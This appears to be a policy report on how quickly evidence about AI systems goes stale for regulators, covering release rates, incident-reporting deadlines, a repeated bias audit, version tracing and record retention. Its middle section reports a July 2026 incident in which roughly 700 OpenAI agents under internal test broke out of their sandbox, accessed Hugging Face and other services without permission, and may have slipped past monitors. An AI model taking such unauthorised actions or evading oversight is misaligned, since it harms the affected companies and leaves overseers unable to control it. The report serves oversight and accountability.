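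The three companies' release dates can be used to check the formulas. Anthropic's 16 release days, from August 2025 to November 2026, span 461 days. On 204 of those days, or 44%, the next model was no more than 15 days away. The share was 31% for both OpenAI and Google over slightly longer periods. With each company's average gap, the random formula gives 39% for Anthropic and 29% for the other two, and the regular formula gives 49% for Anthropic, 34% for OpenAI and 35% for Google. Each actual share lies between the two estimates. Anthropic's average gap is the shortest, so the 28-day column fits its new models better than those of the other two.

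Published research gives a rougher check. According to *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), the models in comparative evaluations had a median age of 15.6 months when the evaluations came out, and a successor was already available in 91.1% of the cases where one could be traced. Putting those two numbers into the random formula gives an interval of about six and a half months between a model and its successor. This roughly agrees with *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which puts the lifetime of a model family at six to nine months. The interval is longer than 70 days because a direct successor to a given model arrives less often than any new flagship from the same company.

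Evidence that is updated once a year, such as New York City's bias audits, can be completely out of date by the next update. Facchini repeated an audit of four language models after about a year. The providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under its old name but no longer behaved as it had in the first audit.

A report can also be out of date about the field even when it is current about one company. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 23 flagship releases by seven developers in the first half of 2026, an average of one every eight days. At that pace, there is an 85% chance of at least one new flagship release during a 15-day reporting period.

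### Time before discovery

Even very short deadlines generally start only when a company learns of an event. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital components, has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that both periods start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

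If an event goes unnoticed for b days, the chance that the system has changed before the report arrives rises to 1 − exp(−(b + D)/u). Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the Claude Code bug. With b set at eight days to match, and a change still every 30 days, the chance is 54% with a 15-day deadline, 31% with 72 hours and 26% with 24 hours, up from 39%, 10% and 3% without the eight days. Under the 72-hour rule, eight of the eleven days between the event and the report would pass before anyone noticed the event.

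Under a 24-hour deadline, the time before discovery, b, is longer than the legal delay, D, whenever a problem goes unnoticed for more than a day. That time depends mostly on how often somebody looks. If a company tests for a fault every 30 days, and the fault is equally likely to appear on any day, it will go unnoticed for 15 days on average, which is as long as California's deadline.

Some changes go unnoticed for much longer. Facchini had models choose whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same identifier. The two audits don't show when the change happened, but if it was equally likely at any time in that year, it had existed for six months on average before the second audit found it. A filing due 15 days after that audit would arrive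 about 198 days after the change, and one due within 72 hours would arrive about 186 days after it. The provider may have known earlier that it had altered something without knowing that the alteration had changed how the model treated founders.

### Where the formulas can mislead

The formulas treat an incident and the next change to the system as unrelated, which is often wrong. A company that finds a serious fault will usually try to fix it, so the system is more likely to change in the days after an incident than on other days. For example, OpenAI repaired GPT-6 Sol and Luna three days after release, so a report due within 72 hours of discovery could easily have arrived after the repair. The percentages above are therefore probably too low for incidents that a company can fix quickly.

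Safety findings can also delay releases. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add tests after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the highest risk level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay kept a regulator's report on the previous flagship current for longer.

Releases by different companies also tend to cluster. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) describes two days in September 2026 that brought four new models, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four Chinese developers released flagships in the week before the Spring Festival, and four did so again between 20 and 24 April. If releases cluster, a regulator's reports on several companies will be current at the same time more often than the 11% figure suggests. They will also go out of date together,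 and the replacements will reach the same officials in the same few days.

People may keep using a model version after the company replaces it. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a six-week half-life for AI models, based on usage data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If this means that traffic to a model halves every six weeks once its successor arrives, 78% of the traffic would remain after 15 days and 23% after 90. A late report on the older model would still describe what many people were using. This doesn't apply when a provider points an alias to a new snapshot or redirects requests, because everyone who uses the old name then moves at once.

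### Changes that do not affect the facts reported

Critics of stricter deadlines can reply that most changes to a system leave a filing accurate, so counting every update as an error would exaggerate the problem. Fixing image handling, for example, doesn't make a company's description of its training data wrong, and a new small model is little evidence of whether a larger one can help make a weapon.

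Suppose that only a fraction q of the changes affect a particular fact, and that these are scattered randomly among the rest. The average interval between changes that matter is u/q. If one change in ten matters and the system changes every 30 days, that interval is 300 days. The chance that a 15-day report is out of date falls from 39% to 5%, and a quarterly report is current 86% of the time instead of 32%. The value of q varies between statements in the same filing. The developer's address might stay correct through a hundred updates, while a measurement of how often a filter blocks harmful requests might be out of date after one.

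Measures of general ability support the critics to some extent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into one index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on that index rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a quarterly report, 45 days old on average, would be less than two points behind, which is smaller than Epoch's margin of uncertainty for a single model's score (three to six points wide). An annual report would be about seven points behind, which is harder to dismiss.

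A general average can hide a specific ability that matters to a regulator. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for hacking. A report on GPT-5.6, which came out 56 days before Astra, would have been only one flagship behind, but it would have missed the fact a cybersecurity official most needed. Yates and colleagues allow for this in their general theory, where the penalty for old information can level off, accelerate, or jump at some point. The formulas for lag count every change equally, so they cannot predict such a jump.

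Old information also keeps some value when it is no longer exact. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* uses the last observation to forecast the present, and the observation's age affects what can be forecast. In Facchini's audits, the model that kept its name still favoured founders from elite universities a year later, but only about four fifths as strongly. An official using the earlier audit would have been right to assume that the bias persisted but wrong to rely on its exact size.

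How much a change matters also depends on how the filing is worded. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative about a past event, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if the tested product routes requests between models. An incident report mainly describes the past, so a later update doesn't make it false, but the report may not show whether the same failure could happen again today.

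The weakness in the critics' reply is that a regulator has to know q to rely on it, and the company usually judges which changes matter. Facchini's second audit found a difference that was not apparent from the model's name or its answers, so even a company's customers could not have counted it.

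## What regulators learned, and when, after OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test accessed outside systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI told the European Commission within about a day of realising that its models were responsible. But the models had first got into Hugging Face's systems nine days before that, and another 37 days passed before anyone published how many AI agents had taken part.

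The table counts days from 11 July, when the models first entered Hugging Face's production systems, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column lists the general-purpose models OpenAI released after that date, with a running total.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days from 11 July | New OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First unauthorised activity, inside OpenAI's own systems | 60 before | |
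| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of the activity | 41–46 before | |
| 11 July | Models enter Hugging Face's production systems | 0 | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 | None |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its models were responsible | 9 | None |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission | 10 at most | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 | None |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 23 | None |
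| 10 August | Californian official says the incident was not reportable | 30 | None |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 44 | None |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 | None |
| 1 October | California reveals its subpoena | 82 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol (4) |
| By 9 October | Commission demands information | 90 | No more (4) |
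| 16 November | California sues | 128 | GPT-6.1 Terra (5) |
| By 24 November | Commission asks further questions | 136 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol (7) |

OpenAI released the last two models the day after California sued. These releases are a poor guide to how outdated the regulators' information was, because the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale since 9 July, also took part. OpenAI had deactivated the research model by 28 July, before any of the attorneys general wrote. Outsiders can't work out the research model's version age because they don't know which internal models came after it.

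### Before OpenAI knew

OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face 69 days after the first unauthorised activity and notified the public a day later. A reporting deadline that started when the company made that link could have affected only that last day.

A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, it noticed that models in training were using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage caused by related activity, but the managers in charge did not realize how significant it was that the team had seen this. OpenAI later accepted that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

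This case shows how unclear it can be when a company "discovers" an incident. If a law had required a report within 15 days of the team's observation, the report would have been due in mid-June, about four weeks before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. No law in force clearly required one, because at that point the models had harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI's account doesn't show that a regulator would have understood the warning better than the company's managers did.

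Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It stopped the activity, reported it to the FBI and published a notice on 16 July, when it did not know which model was behind the attack. The first government agency to learn of the incident therefore probably heard about it from Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate a breach of its own systems. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face about that investigation on 20 July and learned from the reply that the two breaches were the same incident.

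OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have been about nine days before the alert OpenAI received. The company had such monitors in July but was not running them on the tests involved. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

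### The first regulators to hear

Senior Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before disclosing their incidents publicly, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission must have heard about OpenAI's role within roughly a day.

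The officials gave no date for the contact and did not call it a formal incident report. They expected more information from the companies and said they would consider whether to follow up "more formally". They had limited means to do so in July, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. The Next Web reported that the unit that would use those powers had 36 staff.

American state officials acted on public information. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's public notice, 15 attorneys general wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They cited the notice, Hugging Face's interim report and press coverage. They asked OpenAI to preserve records in eleven categories, including any earlier intrusions by its models, and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the incident until it could show that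 the testing was safe.

### What the first account got wrong

OpenAI's (2026) notice of 21 July got the main facts right. It identified Hugging Face as the target, attributed the incident to OpenAI's own models during an internal test, and named GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the other model as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon be using it. In an update a week later, OpenAI corrected this, calling the model an internal research prototype, and disclosed that models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

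The biggest change was in the number of agents. Most people had believed that one or two AI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, which OpenAI had engaged to investigate together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Neither OpenAI's first notice nor the technical report it published alongside METR's findings on 26 August gave a number, but the company confirmed METR's figure.

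In the meantime, officials worked from a narrower account of the incident. The attorneys general wrote on 3 August about "OpenAI's agent", in the singular. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced the letter in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which described the model as one that OpenAI had "released", although the company had said on 28 July that it never meant to release it.

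The number of agents affects what a regulator would investigate. A single stray agent could point to one badly configured test, but if 700 agents were active for six days, a regulator would also ask why nobody noticed. Even so, a regulator already had enough information on 21 July to open an inquiry.

Shorter deadlines would not have given regulators the right number. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had applied, a report would have been due on 23 July. California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August. Both dates fall weeks before METR published its figure, although OpenAI may have had a working estimate earlier. If OpenAI had filed under the EU's Code of Practice on 21 July, its four-weekly updates would have been due by 18 August and 15 September, and only the second would certainly have come after METR's findings. California's law would not have required a correction.

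The August findings cover only part of the incident. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That is about a quarter of the 69 days from the first activity on 12 May to the alert on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. The late-May observation is known because OpenAI disclosed it in its own report.

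### Why California's law did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of the California State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Under that law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody had been hurt.

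KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law excludes safety tests like OpenAI's. This reason is less clear-cut, because the exclusion applies to deception during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. If models deceived their monitors during such a test, the state might still have to decide whether the incident was reportable, even though nobody was hurt.

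If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, so its voluntary public notice came 14 days before the legal deadline. But a state can't rely on voluntary disclosure, because a company that says nothing about a similar incident breaks no reporting rule. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often companies have stayed silent. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

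A spokesperson for the emergency services office defended the threshold, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which might have given the state a source of information other than the company. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since also called for strengthening SB 53.

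### Whether EU law required a report

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that others contest the Act's reach.

Whether a company must report an incident may depend on which models were involved. The research model that did most of the damage was never on the EU market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was, and its agents took part. If the next incident involved only unreleased models, a company could more easily argue that it owed no report, although the AI Office could respond, on an untested reading of the rules, that internal use also counts.

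It is also unclear whether the harm was serious enough for a breach of another company's servers to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 July if counted from 20 July. OpenAI's private notice to the Commission met that deadline if it counted as a report.

A separate case shows how little outsiders can tell about timing. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. Hennis doubts that the case meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with messages falls well short of serious harm to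 property. He suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report it anyway, since it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and the code's signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when that report arrived or which provision it was filed under. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly. If the activity happened in May, as Mission Local wrote in its account of the Reuters story, the public confirmation came at least 99 days later. The Commission presumably knows the filing date and can calculate how long OpenAI took to report, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay".

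### The state investigations

Since SB 53 did not require a report, state officials turned to older laws. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. The subpoena is based on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, and two of its sixteen requests cover other incidents, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI told CNN that day that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities after completing its review, and it published the report two days later.

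In 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring on condition that an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. By 6 September 2026 he had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta said his office had been involved "since the start". On 1 October he revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

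Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

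OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

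Both sides could be largely right. OpenAI has published a good deal about the Hugging Face incident, but Bonta's complaint about obstruction concerns the other incidents, and a detailed report on one doesn't answer a subpoena about all of them. California itself says the figure of 80 came from OpenAI, so the company did supply the number, if not the details. It may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as those about security flaws that others could still exploit. But METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so their independent report can't settle that part of the dispute.

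It is also unclear what the 80 incidents have in common. On 28 July, OpenAI had reported "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed logins on other services. That count covered one kind of behaviour in an unfinished review, so it could be consistent with the higher figure. The 80 could include anything from serious breaches to brief, harmless lapses. Without dates and descriptions, a regulator can't tell whether such incidents are becoming more frequent or whether OpenAI's new safeguards have reduced them.

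Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, repay money that people lost and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The claims about past conduct don't depend on which models OpenAI now sells. Delay is more likely to weaken the request for a change in practices, because OpenAI says it has already changed many of them. By 26 August it had tightened the isolation of its test systems and made monitoring of models' reasoning compulsory for tests of its most capable models that use tools. A court will need to know how OpenAI tests its models at the time of the ruling, as well as how it tested them in July.

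### The Commission's questions

The Commission had known about the incident since July, but its formal demand for information from OpenAI and Anthropic became public only on 9 October, when the German news agency dpa-AFX reported it (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). That was about 80 days after OpenAI first informed the Commission and 68 days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI had released four new models in the meantime. In August the Commission had also sent more general requests to over 30 AI companies.

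The AI Office sent the October demand because it found the documents the two companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. So although the Commission had learned from the early private briefing that something had happened, it still lacked the information it needed 11 weeks later. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

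By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

Like California, the Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents there had been more than four months after the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But it also asked the companies about their current practices, and the answers would be more useful than a better description of the July incident. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month, with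 possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

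## What evidence regulators can use after the system has changed

How long evidence about an AI system stays useful depends on what it describes. A test result describes one version, so it no longer applies to the product on sale once the company replaces that version. Patterns that appear across a whole family of models tend to survive a replacement, although their size can change. Evidence about a company's procedures, such as how it isolates its test systems, holds until the company changes them. Evidence about past conduct, such as whether a company reported a data breach in March 2023, doesn't go out of date, and a regulator can lose it only if somebody deletes the records or a legal time limit expires.

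One document often mixes laboratory results with conclusions about conduct. The Canadian findings on OpenAI, for instance, contained both, and only the conclusions about conduct were unaffected when OpenAI retired the models. An official using an old report therefore has to check whether each statement still applies.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act partly defines when an earlier assessment still applies. As Ferrario and Hatherley read the Act, a substantially modified system no longer counts as the one that was assessed, but the old assessment remains in force after any smaller change.

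### A bias audit repeated after a year

Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, a bias audit counts as evidence for up to a year. That makes sense only if the tool behaves much the same way throughout the year. Facchini tested this assumption on language models from five providers, using 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up and how many euros to invest. Only the founder's profile varied. Names and pronouns signalled a gender and one of six origins. The university was either prestigious (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a lower-ranked one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This produced 216 founder profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

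The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Exactly a year later, Facchini tested the only original model still available under its old identifier, newer models from the same four developers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the third round, on 18 and 19 October 2026, six models each judged six different start-ups. The table shows what had happened to the four original models. Facchini had accessed one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, through Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models.

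| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened | Days after first audit | Notice given | Notice promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI withdrew it from its standard service on 14 May 2026 | 242 | Removal date only | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Mistral Large (November 2024 version) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 259 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | 260 | 3.5 months | None for stable models |
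| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 487 | 3 months | 6 months |

If the first audit had been valid for a year, as in New York, it would have outlasted three of the four models by more than three months. Facchini also read the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, and found that no contract guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and all are shorter than a year. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the company gave about half the time it had promised.

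The main bias persisted. All 16 runs in the September rounds and their October repeats favoured founders from prestigious universities. In the third round, this preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and start-up, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. All 16 runs also gave women more money than men on average.

The size and pattern of the bias changed. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from prestigious universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, under the same model identifier, the gap was €12,966. The model's earlier preference for founders with French names over those with White American names had disappeared. Its penalty for having studied in Britain had shrunk by 79%, and its penalty for having studied in China by 60%.

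Some variation between runs is normal, so Facchini tested whether chance could explain the difference. Chance alone would produce a combined change this large in the nine audited effects about once in 200 attempts. No single effect passed the strictest test on its own. A repeat run five weeks later found nearly the same preference for prestigious universities as in September 2026. For six of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least twice the change over those five weeks.

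Replacing a model can also shift a bias from one output to another that an auditor isn't checking. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from prestigious universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave them about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but the difference in amounts fell to about €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Checking only GPT-4.1's funding decisions would have shown no bias in either year, because the model funded every founder.

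Facchini explains these results with a theory of evidence anchoring. How long an audit remains valid depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or to a class of models, and on whether the organisation responsible for the system also controls changes to it. A bank that runs its own copy of a downloadable model decides when the model changes, so it knows when its audit has expired, but a bank that rents a model from a provider may not find out. In this study, the preference for prestigious universities was shared across the class and lasted, but the evidence was about individual models, and the providers determined when it expired.

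If the theory is right, a regulator could ask auditors to test a provider's successive models together, or hold the provider responsible for what each identifier returns. Testing the class would have predicted well which founders a new model would favour, but poorly how strongly it would favour them. In September 2026 the preference was more than twice as strong in DeepSeek's new model as in GPT-5.6 Sol, relative to the spread of amounts each model gave.

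The study covers one task and ten models, and it tested only the combination of a class-wide property and an outside provider. Facchini chose the preference for prestigious universities partly because it was large and present in every model, and therefore likely to persist. A rarer flaw might disappear with the next release. Facchini also wrote the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so those results illustrate the theory more than they test it. Three of the four replacement models were compared with their predecessors' results from a year earlier, which mixes the effect of a new model with the effect of time.

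The study shows that the one-year validity period of New York's hiring audits has no particular connection with how long a provider will keep the audited model unchanged. It doesn't measure how often those audits fail, because employers' tools differ from a bare language model.

### Linking a safety report to a model

An old test result is easier to use if a regulator can tell exactly which version it describes. Abraham and Bucknall scored companies on how well they support this, using 29 questions on version names, change logs, retirement and safety testing. Nine companies that sell access to their own models averaged 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%). OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). They also rated seven hosts, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, on four separate questions. Six earned three points and Fireworks AI earned two.

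The companies do better at publishing safety results than at showing which version of a product the results apply to. All nine use identifiers that distinguish versions, and seven publish numerical safety metrics, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it tested. Even Anthropic reports some figures for dangerous abilities as the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. None of the nine lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one tested, because the company itself supplies the model name in each reply.

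A model can also be replaced many times under the same identifier. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in 19 months. An investigator would learn little from a complaint that a user "asked deepseek-chat" without the date.

Outsiders who test models themselves to fill the gap may break their contracts. Six of the nine companies either ban benchmarking or restrict use by competitors in terms that might be broad enough to cover it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, even though the company had one of the best transparency scores.

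One rater scored the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently scored the companies a second time, so small differences between them mean little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived pages for counterexamples before accepting them. But they had no access to internal records, and a company may be able to trace its own versions without showing the public how.

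Replicate, one of the hosts, shows that the missing link is technically possible. It identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a code computed from the model's files, so any change to the files produces a different code. It also keeps earlier versions available. An auditor who noted the hash in 2025 could run that version a year later and know that its files had not changed.

### What keeps an old version testable

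An investigator needs a retired model's weights to test it on new questions. Logs are a weaker substitute because they record only the model's answers at the time. The investigator also needs the identifier that links the weights to the product and, for a deployed system, the system prompt, filters and settings used with them.

Sometimes another company still hosts a copy of a model that its developer has retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Amazon offered one Cohere model for 338 days after Cohere had stopped selling it directly. A hosted copy may not behave like the original. For example, Microsoft applies its own content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts.

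Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. Facchini's review lists no such promise from the other providers. Anthropic's notice period appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. If the same is true of the promise about weights, a customer or regulator could not rely on it as a contractual right. The weights alone would also not reproduce everything users encountered. For example, when Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service in July 2026, it used the same weights but a new safety filter.

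Article 18 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep certain records for ten years after the system goes on the market, much longer than most models last. These records include the technical documentation, the documentation of the quality management system, and any decisions by outside assessors, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 18*. The list does not include model weights. Eight years after a launch, an authority could still read how a company had tested a recruitment system but might have no way to run it. If the system was built on a rented model with a typical life of 18 months, the authority might be unable to run it for most of the ten years.

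Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, where those logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (see activeMind.legal's *Article 19*). A provider that kept only the minimum could have deleted every log from the time of one annual audit before the next one began. An authority might argue that the system's purpose calls for a longer period, since an unfair pattern in hiring or lending can take many months to show. Neither this duty nor the one in Article 18 applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, in line with the postponement of the other high-risk rules.

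Auditors lose records too. Facchini's software did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025. For three of the four models, the providers' billing records roughly matched the study's count of input. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back to September 2025, so only the code from that time shows that the study called GPT-4.1. The prompts survived, and the prompt files from both years were identical, so a change in the questions cannot explain the different answers.

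### Evidence that privacy law may require companies to delete

Chatbot logs contain whatever people typed, including medical details, family disputes and other people's names. The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its purpose. Article 19 of the AI Act lets data protection law override the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, so an authority that wants logs kept longer will need stronger reasons.

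In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI over copyright and wanted to search the output for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, and it objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

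A regulator investigating a change in a chatbot's behaviour would want much the same material. The case suggests it could limit the intrusion by asking for a random sample, or for chats from the weeks before and after a known update, instead of everything. Removing names and account details reduces the risk to users but may not eliminate it, because people describe themselves in ways that software can miss. The company would also have to store the model version with each chat. Otherwise, the regulator could not tell which version had produced which answers in a sample that spans an update.

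Weights can raise the same conflict, because a model may have memorised personal data from its training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a regulator may in some cases order a company to erase a model developed by processing personal data unlawfully. If the AI Office wanted to test that model, the regulator and the AI Office would have to agree on who acts first, for example by letting the AI Office finish its evaluation before the model is erased. The AI Act's retention rules don't address this, since they don't require companies to keep weights.

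### The AI Office's questions and its power to test models

In its first formal use of the AI Act against model providers, the Commission asked mostly about procedures. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, its AI Office sent each of them a document titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating models and reporting serious incidents.

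The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists questions about how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release.

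These questions suit a market in which products change quickly. OpenAI released seven models in the three months after the requests, but an accurate answer about how it protects its weights could have applied to all of them. Answers about procedures still become outdated when a company changes its practice, as OpenAI did that summer when it tightened the isolation of its test systems. Answers would be more useful if they said when each practice began, because officials could then tell which models were released before and after the change.

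Formal requests also create evidence. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each one to state its purpose and deadline and to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A false answer is an act on a particular date, so the company remains liable for it whatever happens to the model it described. The informal conversations that precede formal requests offer less protection, because the duty to warn of fines applies only to the requests. The Commission calls these conversations "technical compliance dialogues", describes them as a first tool of choice and expects to intensify them.

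Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself to check a provider's compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Uuk reported that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, though Article 92 does not require a consultation to wait for a meeting.

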